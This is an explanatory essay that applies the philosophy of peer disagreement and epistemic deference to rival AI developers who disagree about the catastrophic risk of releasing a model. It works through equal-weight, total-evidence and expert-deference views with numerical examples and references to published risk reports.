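# Deferring to Superiors and Peers in Disagreements among AI Developers

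## What makes another AI developer a peer, a superior or an inferior?

A handful of companies build AI systems at or near the frontier of capability. These frontier developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and therefore about when to release a new one, hold it back or stop training altogether. Philosophers study the general problem in the epistemology of disagreement, which asks what someone should believe after learning that another person considered the same question and reached a different answer. Most of their advice depends on how good a judge the other person is. When a surgeon and a patient disagree, for example, almost no one would give both the same advice.

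Suppose developer A plans to release a new model and estimates a 2% chance that the release will cause a catastrophe. Developer B, a rival that has looked into the same plan, estimates a 20% chance. Both think nobody should release a model if that chance is above 5%, so A intends to go ahead and B thinks A should stop. Both estimates are sincere, and both developers want to avoid the catastrophe.

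The 2% and the 20% are credences, which are degrees of belief that philosophers write as probabilities between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) counts any difference in confidence as a disagreement, even between two people who both think the claim is true. Credences make it awkward to say who was right. If A releases the model and nothing happens, B can fairly point out that an event with a 20% chance doesn't happen four times in five. It helps to ask both companies a yes-or-no question, such as whether the evidence supports a chance above 5%. A would say no and B would say yes, so one of them must be wrong.

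### Ranking the other judge

Before hearing company B's answer to a question, company A can ask which of them would more likely be right if they disagreed. If A thinks the odds are even, B is A's epistemic peer on that question. B is A's epistemic superior if A thinks B would more likely be right, and A's epistemic inferior if A thinks B would more likely be wrong. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006), a paper on how to take an adviser's opinion into account, defines a peer this way and extends the comparison to superiors and inferiors.

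A developer is a peer, a superior or an inferior only on a particular question. Elga gives the example of an adviser who is a peer in arithmetic but less than a peer in disputes about euthanasia. B might know far more than A about pathogens and far less about hacking. The chance of a catastrophe depends on both, so A may have to rank B on each subject before ranking B on the overall question.

The ranking is also A's opinion of B, and A can be wrong. For this reason, Frances (2012), in *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors*, refers to "recognized" peers and superiors. Whether B counts as one depends on what A would have admitted about B just before hearing B's view. An earlier survey, *Disagreement* (Frances, 2010), orders possible dissenters by how much they should worry a believer, from Frances's five-year-old daughter through a bright undergraduate, a colleague, a recognized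 peer and a crowd of geniuses to an infallible God. People are sure how to respond at either end but not in the middle, where rival AI companies fall.

### What puts a developer in a good position to judge

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists eight factors that determine how likely someone is to answer a question correctly. Here they are, with an invented entry for each company.

| Factor | A and B | Better placed |
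|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | B has the stronger team of assessors | B |
| Evidence | A has the model itself and its training records; B has A's published tests | A |
| Background knowledge | B has spent years studying how deployed systems fail | B |
| Time | A spent six months on the question, B three weeks | A |
| Distractions | A's assessors are also preparing the launch | B |
| Bias | A earns money from the release; B gains a little from a delay | B |
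| Attentiveness | A's staff read every test result, B's read a sample | A |
| Intellectual virtues | A is quicker to admit a mistake | A |

A and B are unequal on every line, but they can still be peers. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, peers need only be about equally likely to be right once all their advantages and disadvantages are counted. Two companies that matched on every line would also be peers, but we are unlikely to find such a pair.

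Some philosophers have nevertheless defined peers by equality in the ingredients of good judgment. Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, traces this usage to Gary Gutting, who required equality in qualities such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and to Thomas Kelly, who added equal familiarity with the evidence and arguments. The definition works well enough for two people adding the same column of numbers. In a complicated dispute, Simpson argues, the two sides will almost never have the same evidence or mix of abilities, but neither can infer from this alone who is better placed to judge. He thinks a person may downgrade an opponent only if she has an independent reason to believe that the differences favour her own side. This matters for AI companies because each has private data, and if lacking some of the evidence disqualified a critic,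 no developer would ever have to listen to another.

The list does not show how to weigh its factors against one another, such as six months of study against a stronger team. Martin (2020) raises a deeper problem in *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* Any ranking of judges assumes some view of what makes a person competent on the question, and the disputants may not share one. A might think that only people who have trained very large models understand them, while B might think that competence depends on a record of foreseeing how technology goes wrong. Each could then rank itself first without making an error in reasoning. Martin concludes that a ranking is good only relative to such assumptions. That seems right, but rankings are still very useful where the disputants share the assumptions, and A and B presumably agree that a distracted assessor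 is worse than an alert one.

Often A will have no idea how B compares. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a neighbour who disagrees about whether property taxes will rise next year, when one knows nothing of how closely she follows local politics. The entry tentatively concludes that one should respond as one would to a peer, and it offers an analogy with weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but someone who cannot tell which of them is heavier will plan much as if they did. In practice, this case differs from a disagreement with a known peer because a company that doesn't know how its rival compares can find out.

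### Equally reliable, or equally likely to be right in a dispute?

A could also compare the two companies by how likely each is to get the answer right, without supposing that they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls an equal on this measure a "likelihood peer" and an equal in a disagreement a "conditional peer." Two examples show how these kinds of peer can differ.

In one example, a person is very confident that global warming is happening. His friend Taylor knows the basic facts about the expert consensus as well as he does and respects it as much. He thinks she is as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly, so she is his likelihood peer. But if he learned that Taylor denies global warming, he would put the chance that he is right and she is wrong at 95%, which makes her his conditional inferior. Because he expected her to agree, he would take her denial mostly as a sign that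 something had gone wrong with her.

The other example is about mathematics homework. Janice and Danny get nearly the same grades, and they know their record on the problems where their answers differed: Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong in the remaining 20%. Before the next ordinary problem, Danny should expect that if they differ again, her answer is as likely to be right as his. Janice is his peer on both measures. (She is his peer although neither of them reaches 50%. The same can happen to A and B if the question is what the exact figure should be, since the evidence might support neither 2% nor 20%.)

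Suppose A has sold a small, weak model for two years without a serious incident, and respects B's assessors as much as its own. If B announced that this model was about to cause a catastrophe, A would suspect that B had made a mistake. A has no such settled view about the new release, and in past disputes over new models each company has had to concede about half the time. B is therefore a likelihood peer on both models but a conditional peer only on the new one.

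Elga prefers the conditional notion and defends it in a footnote. However clever, honest and well informed someone thinks a friend is, it would be odd to call her a peer on a claim while thinking that she is more likely to be mistaken if they disagree about it. The conditional odds are also the ones that apply in practice, because A already has a disagreement by the time it needs advice about one. They can be much more lopsided than the unconditional odds. Suppose B gets yes-or-no questions of this sort right 90% of the time and A 80%, with independent errors. B alone is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and A alone in 8% (0.8 × 0.1), so when they disagree, B is right about 69% of the time.

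The conditional notion is hazardous because, if A may count its confidence in its own answer, it can turn anybody into an inferior just by being sure enough. The two accounts differ on when to make the comparison. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, the believer makes it after forming a belief, which is how Taylor comes to be demoted. In Elga's account, which is safer for a company with a product to sell, people make it before they think the disputed issue through or, if it is too late for that, with their detailed reasoning on the issue set aside. It is certainly too late for A, so A has to leave out its own case for the 2% and say whom it would expect to be right, given what it knows about the two companies' staff, data and past record.

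A may still use what it learns about the circumstances of the disagreement. Elga imagines a friend who cannot think straight in hot weather. If you disagree with her on a hot day, you should go by how well she judges in the heat, whatever her general ability. Similarly, if A learns that B wrote its assessment over a weekend, A ranks B lower without having to assume that 2% is correct.

### Whose judgment is the company's?

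"A thinks" is shorthand, because A has thousands of employees and they don't all agree. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen, in *Group Disagreement*, treat a group's belief as the output of a rule that takes the members' beliefs as input. They compare two groups of three, each with two members who believe a claim and one who does not. One group goes by majority vote and so believes the claim. The other adopts the third member's view and so does not. The groups disagree although opinion is split the same way in each. Perhaps two of the three senior people at both A and B think the risk is under 5%, and the companies disagree only because A takes a vote while B follows its chief executive, who is the third. A would then learn much less from B's dissent than it might suppose.

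A company's view could mean what its chief executive says in an interview, what its safety staff think, or what it publishes. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued its first Risk Report, an assessment of how far its systems pose catastrophic risks. Such a report can reasonably be treated as the company's judgment, because people with power over the decision may have to approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that if the decision to proceed rests partly on how much risk the company adds to what already exists, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. A commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the veto points on big advances in capability among the most important commitments, and lists the chief science officer and the chief executive alongside the board and the Trust.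 Since April 2026 Anthropic has also let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report.

A published risk rating is still much less precise than a credence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. Two developers could both write "low" even if their probability estimates differed by a factor of ten. A rating can also be better or worse than the argument given for it. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, outside evaluators with access to some non-public material did not think that the February report adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research.

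For A and B, the company's judgment here means the assessment it acts on, which is the one accepted by whoever can approve or block the release. The safety staff's opinions still matter under this definition. If half of A's own assessors side with B, A's management disagrees with both B and a group of people who have seen the training records.

### Facts, values and what to do

A and B have the same 5% limit, so they disagree only about a fact. Suppose instead that both put the chance at 20%, but A would accept anything up to 25% because it expects the model to speed up medicine. They would then agree about the danger but disagree about how much danger the benefits justify. The idea of a better-placed judge is harder to apply here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia confines its discussion to disputes where there is a fact of the matter or where the parties can reasonably believe there is one.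 In real arguments, people often mix up these two kinds of disagreement. An executive who calls a risk "acceptable" is judging both how likely the harm is and how much risk to accept, and listeners can't tell which judgment they object to.

A and B could disagree seriously about the chance, putting it at 1% and 4%, and still both be content with the release. Action also has no middle position. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor, Laksha, whose colleagues agree that surgery and medication are too close to call. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but her patient goes without surgery for every day she spends thinking. Whether A's doubt leads to caution or the opposite depends only on what happens by default. If A doesn't decide about a release, the model stays unreleased, but if A doesn't decide about a training run that is already going, the run continues.

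Even a complete theory of what A should believe would not settle how A should act. Frances asks whether someone who ought to lower her confidence must also act differently, and whether she might owe it to others to act differently even if she may keep her confidence. Both questions arise for a company whose product could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such disagreements can matter so much. They imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead, so the planet cools. This can happen even if no country is selfish or biased. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for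 everyone. Harmful steps therefore happen too often, and more often as the number of actors grows. If A's 2% estimate is an honest mistake and A releases the model, everyone is exposed to the danger, including B, despite B's estimate of 20%.

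## How far should a developer move towards a peer that disagrees?

Suppose A sets aside its argument for the 2% estimate, compares the two companies and decides that B is its peer on the new release. A could keep its estimate, which philosophers call steadfastness, or move towards B's estimate because B disagrees, which they call conciliation. The best-known view in the debate is that A should conciliate a lot.

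### The equal weight view

Elga's equal weight view holds that when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should be "your prior conditional probability that you would be right." It is prior because it leaves out your reasoning on the disputed point, and conditional because it takes into account circumstances such as a friend's trouble with hot weather. With a peer, it is 50% unless something unusual has happened. It doesn't go up because the reasoning is yours, or even because the reasoning is correct.

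The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits the view into three claims. The first, Defeat, is that a peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. The second, Equal Weight, is that this reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right. The third, Independence, is that your reasons for discounting the peer must not depend on your reasoning about the disputed question.

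In the standard example, from the philosopher David Christensen, he and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. He works out in his head that each of them owes $43. A friend who is just as good at such sums gets $45, and both are highly confident. Christensen thinks he should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. He could favour his own figure if his friend had drunk too much, or if he had checked his sum and she had not. But he can't reason that the answer is $43 and so she must be wrong, because anyone could dismiss any critic that way.

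He should divide his confidence between the two answers rather than conclude that they owe $44 each, which neither of them believes.

### Why A can't trust itself just a little more

Many people would accept that A should take B seriously but would still let A favour its own judgment somewhat. Elga calls this the extra weight view and argues against it with what philosophers call the bootstrapping argument.

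Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races, and you start out thinking you are equally good at judging who won. Nobody tells you the results. Whenever you disagree, you think it 70% likely that you are right and your friend is wrong, so even the first disagreement gives you a little evidence that you are the better judge. If you treat the races as independent, the chance that you were right in more than half of your disagreements is about 85% after ten and above 99.99% after a hundred. You are then almost certain that you have the better record, though you have only compared judgments with someone you took to be your equal.

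Elga calls this absurd, which seems right. It would be absurd even if you really were the better judge, since nothing you had seen would have shown that you were. The exact figure of 70% doesn't matter much. If you trusted yourself at 55%, a thousand disagreements would still make you about 99.9% sure that you had been right in most of them. Likewise, a person who always gave a peer more than half the weight would end up convinced that he was the worse judge, again without any outside check.

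A's safety team would be bootstrapping if it reviewed its past disputes with B, relied on its own judgment to decide that B had usually been alarmist, and concluded that B was a poor judge. It needs some other way to find out who was right.

Some philosophers defend a degree of self-trust anyway. Richard Foley argues that a person is entitled to use the faculties and opinions he has confidence in, even when other people are challenging them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a novice could use the same argument to ignore an expert.

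David Enoch accepts some bootstrapping. According to Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Enoch reasons that everybody has to start from their own beliefs, so when A compares the two estimates, it sees its own as fact and B's as opinion. A may then lower its trust in both companies, but more so in B. Justin objects that Enoch counts one disagreement twice, once against A's estimate and once against B's competence. That objection seems too quick, because a single fact can bear on two questions. If two thermometers in a room show different temperatures, you have reason to doubt both the readings and the instruments. A better objection is that B can reason in the same way and lower its trust in A more.

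### What happens to the 2%

The equal weight view clearly answers the yes-or-no question. A should think it 50% likely that the evidence supports a chance above 5%, which is already awkward for a company that was about to release the model.

It is less clear what probability A should now give the catastrophe. The simplest method is to average 2% and 20%, which gives 11%. This makes sense if A thinks that one of the two figures is correct and has no idea which. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product). A's odds are 1 to 49 and B's are 1 to 4, so the mean is 1 to 14, or 6.7%. To reach it, A multiplies its odds by 3.5 and B divides its odds by 3.5, so the two companies move equally far in proportion.

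Both results are above 5%, so by its own standard A should now hold the model back. B's estimate falls too, but not by enough to change what B thinks A should do. The outcome depends on where the limit lies. If B had said 6%, the plain average would have been 4%, and B would have agreed to the release.

Elga doesn't think his view always requires averaging, partly because you can rate the same adviser differently on different subjects. In his more general formulation, A would ask how likely a catastrophe is given that its own assessors arrived at 2% and B's at 20%, leaving aside the reasoning behind either figure. Suppose A knew that B's first estimates were usually twice what B settled on after a second look. A could correct for that without violating Independence, because B's habit has nothing to do with A's case for the 2%.

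Simple averaging can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Justin reports that David Jehle and Branden Fitelson found this problem when two people are peers on some claims but not on others. Suppose developer A gives a 1% chance to a catastrophe involving pathogens, 1% to one involving hacking and 98% to neither, while developer B's figures are 15%, 5% and 80%. If A regards B as a peer only on pathogens and averages only that figure, its pathogen estimate rises to 8% and its probabilities add up to 107%. Jehle and Fitelson suggest changing the other probabilities as little as possible to bring the total back to 100%.

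The order in which A hears from its peers can also change its final estimate, though it shouldn't. If A averages with B and then with a company C that says 8%, it ends up at 9.5%. If it hears from C first, it ends up at 12.5%. A can avoid this by averaging all three original estimates at once, which gives 10%.

The next table shows where A would end up if it rejected the equal weight view and gave B less than half the weight.

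| Weight A gives B | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 6.7% |

With plain averaging, A's combined estimate reaches the 5% line if A gives B's estimate a sixth of the weight. With the geometric mean, A has to give it about 38%. A company that gives its own estimate 70% of the weight would therefore hold the model back under plain averaging but release it under the geometric mean. Because the choice of formula can matter as much as the philosophy of disagreement, A should choose one before it hears B's estimate.

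### Does the original evidence still count?

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves no role for the evidence that the two people were arguing about. Suppose two peers study the same evidence for a hypothesis, and one ends up 80% confident and the other 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. But suppose the evidence really does make the hypothesis unlikely, and the second person recognized this while the first misread it. Kelly agrees that both may have to move, but he finds it implausible that they should move equally far.

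Another of his examples is more worrying for AI companies. Two peers misread evidence that supports 30% confidence, and arrive at 70% and 90%. They split the difference and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable confidence for both, although each has learned only that somebody else made a similar mistake. Developers could do the same with risk. If the evidence supported a 10% chance of catastrophe and two companies had put it at 1% and 3%, they would agree on 2%, and each would think the other had confirmed its work.

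Defenders of the equal weight view have two replies, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Christensen argues that each person responded properly to the other's opinion, even though the belief they end up with still contains the original error. Jonathan Matheson would say that the belief itself is reasonable. The entry's example is a logician who makes a subtle mistake in a proof and shows it to a capable colleague, who approves it. The logician can reasonably be confident in the result, even though the proof is invalid. These are good replies to the charge of irrationality, but they wouldn't make a release any safer if both developers had misread the evidence.

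In 2005, Kelly had given the original evidence even more importance. According to the right reasons view, which he then defended, the peer who read the shared evidence correctly may keep their belief, and the one who misread it should revise theirs. He argued that the two peers' opinions cancel each other out, leaving only the evidence. He also thought that if you treat someone's belief as evidence in addition to the evidence behind it, you count the same evidence twice.

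By the later paper he had changed his mind. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. They are all wrong, but it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. And if all the verdicts together should lower her confidence, the first should have lowered it a little. Otherwise she could disregard each verdict in turn and end up as confident as she began.

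Kelly now holds what he calls the total evidence view. On this view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what your peers made of it, and no general rule fixes how much each counts. If A's evidence really does support 2%, A may end up closer to 2% than the equal weight view allows, but it should normally move at least a little. If the evidence supports something nearer 20%, A should move most of the way. A can't easily tell which of these situations it is in, but Kelly argues that people who reason well usually have some imperfect awareness of having done so. That is a weak basis for deciding on a release, but it is better than the right reasons view, under which A and B would each conclude that only the other should move.

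Kelly and Elga agree that peer opinion counts for more as the number of peers grows. If 99 people you consider your equals at arithmetic independently get the same answer, and it differs from yours, you should adopt theirs. But Kelly warns against being impressed by numbers when people have influenced one another. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction about language that most of those trained at Harvard rejected. If companies C and D sided with B after reading B's report, A would have something closer to one independent opinion than to three.

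Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one level of confidence. If it supports a range, two people could disagree and both be reasonable, as jurors sometimes are. Justin replies that conciliation is about accuracy. Two peers with different starting assumptions might both be rational, but they can't both be right, and their disagreement is a sign that somebody has made a mistake. Accuracy is surely what matters for A, because a reasonable estimate of 2% won't help anyone if the model causes a catastrophe.

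### Evidence that only one company has

A could object that B has never seen its training records, so the two haven't judged the same evidence. Peter van Inwagen defends steadfastness on similar grounds, arguing that a person may have an insight he can't put into words, and that a peer who lacks it hasn't considered all of his evidence.

Richard Feldman replies that the peer may have private evidence too. He imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window at a college quad. One seems to see the dean there, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share the visual experience with the other, yet Feldman thinks both should become much less sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that private evidence helps you only if you have a special reason to think it is better than the other person's, and that its being yours is not such a reason.

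B has private evidence too, perhaps from its own models. A would need some reason to think that its training records are better evidence about this release than B's experience is. It might have one, since the records concern the model in question. But A can show B its records, unlike van Inwagen's insight, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If B then lowers its estimate to 4%, the practical disagreement is over. If B still says 20% after reading everything, A can no longer attribute the difference to missing data.

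Until they do this, even Kelly would have A treat the two estimates equally. He thinks the original evidence can favour one peer over the other once they have compared notes, because each can then inspect how the other reached a conclusion. When you don't know how someone reached a view, he says, it is reasonable to give it the same standing as your own until you learn more. So Kelly, a critic of the equal weight view, would give much the same advice as Elga to rivals that keep their reasoning secret.

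### When a peer's answer is absurd

The equal weight view lets you dismiss a peer in some cases. Suppose two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first can be fairly sure that her friend made a mistake. Elga's explanation is that, before doing the sum, she would have given her friend even odds of being right in an ordinary disagreement, but much worse odds in one where his answer struck her as insane. How his answer strikes her is a circumstance of the disagreement, so she may take it into account without relying on her own arithmetic. But if her friend finds $28 just as insane, and each of them has had to back down in about half of their past disagreements of this kind, the odds are even again.

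B's estimate is ten times A's, just as $280 is ten times $28. But diners know roughly what a modest meal costs, and nobody knows the dangers of a new model that well. A thinks 20% is alarmist, but B probably thinks just as strongly that 2% is reckless, and neither company has the better record in such disputes. A therefore isn't justified in dismissing B's estimate.

Kelly explains a similar case differently. If your friend says that everyone owes $450 and the whole bill comes to less than that, the evidence against the answer is so strong that your friend's opinion hardly matters. The example suggests that a developer could ask whether a rival's answer fails a check that the rival would also accept. Suppose B put the chance of a catastrophe at 30% in the first month after release and 20% in the first year. The year includes the month, so A could set both figures aside until B corrected them.

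Jennifer Lackey would go further. She says that if a colleague denied that 2 + 2 = 4, she could reasonably trust his judgment less, because her own belief was so well justified to begin with. She also knows that she is sober and sincere, and she can't be as sure that he is. Christensen replies with an example in which you have a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, and a friend is highly confident that it lost. She adds up the numbers on it, compares the total with the winning number and becomes more confident still. Then you do the same sum and announce that you have won. Although she was very confident, she shouldn't conclude that something is wrong with you. A is in a similar position if its 2% estimate rests mainly on earlier releases having gone well, because B might be warning about an exception.

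Justin makes a related point with the case of a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel and is highly confident of it. Her co-pilot points out that a lack of oxygen at their altitude may be impairing her reasoning without her noticing, and that pilots in that state get such calculations right only half the time. She can't answer him by saying how sure she is about the fuel.

But Justin proposes a narrower version of Independence that would let A use more of what it knows. In his example, an editor denies that the Black Death happened, and his colleague has just read an article about it. They are peers on common historical knowledge, so she may not dismiss him by citing what everyone learns at school, but she may cite the article if she doubts that he knows anything beyond the basics. Similarly, A couldn't dismiss B by citing its own reading of the published tests, but it could cite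 the training records. Justin admits that the proposal leaves some cases open, including what the colleague should do if the editor has read the same article. The proposal looks too generous for AI companies, because each nearly always has something that the other hasn't read. Each could then dismiss the other, and Feldman's reply to van Inwagen would apply again.

### Does the equal weight view defeat itself?

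Philosophers still disagree about how far to move towards a peer, and critics use this disagreement against the equal weight view. The view implies that its defenders should stop being confident in it if they have peers who reject it. Elga replied in a 2010 paper that a fundamental principle about how to form beliefs has to exempt itself. On his account, a person should give a peer's opinion equal weight on questions like restaurant bills and the risks of AI, but not on whether the equal weight view is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some philosophers find this exemption arbitrary.

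Christensen's defence is easier to accept. Suppose you think about a claim for ten minutes and decide that it is true. You then learn that a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed than you, thought about it at length and independently concluded that it is false. Surely you should change your mind. If a thousand such people also rejected the principle that you should defer in cases like this, the principle would require you to abandon it, but it could still be true.

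In 2014 Errol Lord published what he called an obituary for conciliation. Ten years later Jonathan Dixon argued that there was no hope for it, because any defence against the self-defeat charge would use premises that peers also dispute. Justin replies that this is much less damaging if people adjust their credences instead of suspending judgment whenever a peer disagrees. If eight philosophers out of ten gave conciliation a credence of 80% and two gave it 10%, the average would be 66%, and all ten could still think it was probably true. Conciliation could therefore survive a poll of philosophers, but Justin doesn't claim to know how the poll would turn out.

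He also leaves open whether evidence about your own reliability should change your belief about the original question at all. Michael Titelbaum, for example, argues that a correct response to the evidence stays correct whatever other people think. Justin concludes only that if such evidence should change your belief, then conciliation between peers probably follows.

A company can't justify staying at 2% on the grounds that the debate is unsettled, because steadfastness is just as controversial as conciliation. Suppose A thought it equally likely that it should move to 11% and that it should stay at 2%. If it averaged the two, it would get 6.5%, which is still above the limit.

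## When should a developer defer to a superior, and how completely?

Rival companies are rarely exact equals. If A compared staff, data and past record and decided that B was the better judge of the new release, B would be A's epistemic superior, and A should give B's judgment more weight than its own. Philosophers call it deference when someone lets another person's judgment determine their own, wholly or in part.

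### Giving a better judge more weight

Elga applies the same rule to superiors as to peers, but with a superior, A's prior probability of being right is below 50%. It was about 31% in the earlier example, where B is right 90% of the time and A 80%. If B says the evidence supports a risk above 5% and A says it doesn't, A should be 69% confident that B is right.

A small difference in ability justifies only a small difference in the weight given to each person's opinion. If B were right 80% of the time and A 78%, B would be right in 53% of their disagreements, so A should treat B almost as a peer.

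The bootstrapping argument also applies to superiors, although Elga states it only for peers. If A gave B only even odds in every dispute, A would eventually conclude that B was no better a judge, without having checked any answers.

In the original case, where A says 2% and B says 20%, giving B a weight of 69% moves A's estimate to about 14% by plain averaging and about 10% by the geometric mean of the odds. With equal weights, the results were 11% and 6.7%. This is partial deference, because A's own estimate keeps a weight of 31%.

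### Complete deference

Elga defers completely to his local weather forecaster. If she gives a 60% chance of rain, so does he. In his terminology he treats her as an expert, which means that for any claim H about the weather:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

P stands for your credences, P′ for the adviser's, and the vertical bar means "given that." When you learn the adviser's credence in H, you adopt it.

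To treat someone as an expert, you have to trust both her information and her judgment. A drunk forecaster may have all the data but lack the judgment to use it. A sober forecaster with excellent judgment may still lack information that you have. Elga imagines that he is secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain, and that a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't ignore her forecast, but he shouldn't adopt it either, because the seeding makes rain much more likely. He should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding, which might be 70%.

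Elga calls this treating the adviser as a guru:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

X is all the relevant information that you have and she lacks. If there is none, the two formulas give the same answer.

A developer's adviser can also be its own future self. If A somehow knew that its review in six months would put the risk at 8%, it would be odd for A to keep its estimate at 2% today. But A should treat that review as a guru, not an expert, because companies lose information over time. The engineer who knows why a test was abandoned, for example, may have left by then. A also shouldn't defer to a future judgment that it expects to be impaired. Elga borrows Christensen's example of a man who expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive. That expected confidence gives him no reason to believe now that he will be able to drive then.

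### A failed test that the superior hasn't seen

In a variant of this case, B, which A regards as its superior, puts the risk of A's release at 1%, and A puts it at 2%. A also knows, and B doesn't, that a safeguard against misuse of the model has failed an internal test. A's assessors already took the failure into account when they arrived at 2%. They think such a failure is only about twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. B has studied many more of these failures and would judge this one ten times as likely if the danger is real.

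To treat B as a guru, A starts from B's 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A then multiplies those odds by ten, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. The result is odds of 10 to 99, or about 9%.

| What A does with B's opinion | A's estimate | With a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2% | Release |
| Averages the two figures | 1.5% | Release |
| Treats B as an expert | 1% | Release |
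| Treats B as a guru | 9% | Hold back |

The last figure is higher than either company's own estimate. Both companies thought the release was safe enough, but B, the better judge, would oppose it if it knew what A knows. Averaging is a mistake here because it lowers A's estimate, while applying B's judgment to A's information would raise it. A's estimate would exceed the limit even if B counted the failure as only slightly more than 5.2 times likelier, rather than ten.

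X has to include all of A's extra information, not only the dramatic part. Suppose the factor of ten comes from B's view that a dangerous model would fail this test half the time and a safe one 5% of the time. If A had run three independent versions of the test and the model had passed two, the estimate would be 2.7%, and A could go ahead. A company that wants to launch is more likely to make the opposite mistake and remember only the passes.

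Private evidence can also be reassuring. Suppose B said 20%, and A held a result that B would consider ten times more likely if the model were safe than if it were not. If A deferred completely to B's judgment, it would estimate 2.4%. A would welcome such a result, so it should check carefully that B really would assign the factor of ten.

The hard part of using the formula is that A has to predict what B would conclude from a test B hasn't seen, and A has already admitted to being the worse judge of such things. If A uses its own factor of two, it gets 2% again and has hardly deferred to B. A could instead ask how much B would raise its estimate if a safeguard of this type failed a test of this type. The two companies would do best to settle the answers for a list of tests before either runs any, so that the question doesn't reveal the result.

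### What secrecy does to deference

When companies keep their test results secret, a superior's published estimate should affect each of them differently. A company C with no private results could reasonably adopt B's 1%, but A can't, because B reached that estimate without knowing about the failed test. For the same reason, A can't defend its release by pointing out that the best judge in the industry considers the model safe.

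The problem gets worse when several companies have secrets. Suppose A, C and D all rely on the same type of safeguard, and B gives a 1% chance to the claim that this type will fail disastrously in wide use. Each of the three has privately seen one failure that B would count as ten times likelier if the claim were true. Each treats B as a guru and arrives at 9%. But if the three failures are independent pieces of evidence, together they raise the odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of 91%. None of the companies has reasoned badly, but all are far too optimistic because each has seen only one of the three failures.

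Secrecy can also make it hard for A to know how much its own evidence adds. Suppose B knows that A ran the test and that A publishes only good results. B may have guessed from A's silence that the test went badly. B's 1% would then already partly account for the failure, and A would count that part twice if it multiplied by the full ten.

The simplest solution is for A to show B the result and ask for a new estimate. A then has no extra information to adjust for and doesn't have to guess what B would think.

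### Should a superior's judgment replace A's own reasons?

Some philosophers think deference should go further. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the commands of a political authority replace a person's own reasons for action, and Linda Zagzebski has extended the idea to belief. Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority* that, for Zagzebski, an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" on the question rather than being added to them. This view, called preemption, applies only when one person is much better placed than the other. Jäger says we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

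The main argument for preemption is about track records. On a hundred questions like those in the earlier example, both companies are right on 72, only B on 18, only A on 8, and neither on 2. If A always follows B, it gets 90 right. If it keeps its own answer in half of their disputes, it gets 85. Raz concludes that A can match the authority only by letting the authority's judgment replace its own altogether.

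This is a good argument about which answer to pick, but it doesn't show how confident to be. A could follow B in every dispute and still think B had only a 69% chance of being right in each. A has to compare a probability with a limit, so knowing which answer is more likely to be right isn't enough.

The argument also assumes that A can't tell which disputes it is likely to be right about. Suppose A has private evidence in 8 of the 26 disputes and is right in 6 of those 8. If it overrides B in those 8 and follows B in the rest, it gets 94 questions right, more than either company does alone.

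Grundmann gives a more careful argument in *Preemptive Authority*. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that they are. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and he was much better at working out what it showed. If Sara combines his verdict with her own reading of that experience, her credence will differ at least slightly from his. Sara herself thinks his credence was the best response to the evidence, so hers is probably worse.

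A developer that defers can mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Suppose B has read a test that A published, judged its result five times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, and arrived at a 1% probability of danger. If A adopts the 1% and then multiplies the odds by five because of the same test, it gets 4.8%, nearly five times what B thinks the evidence supports.

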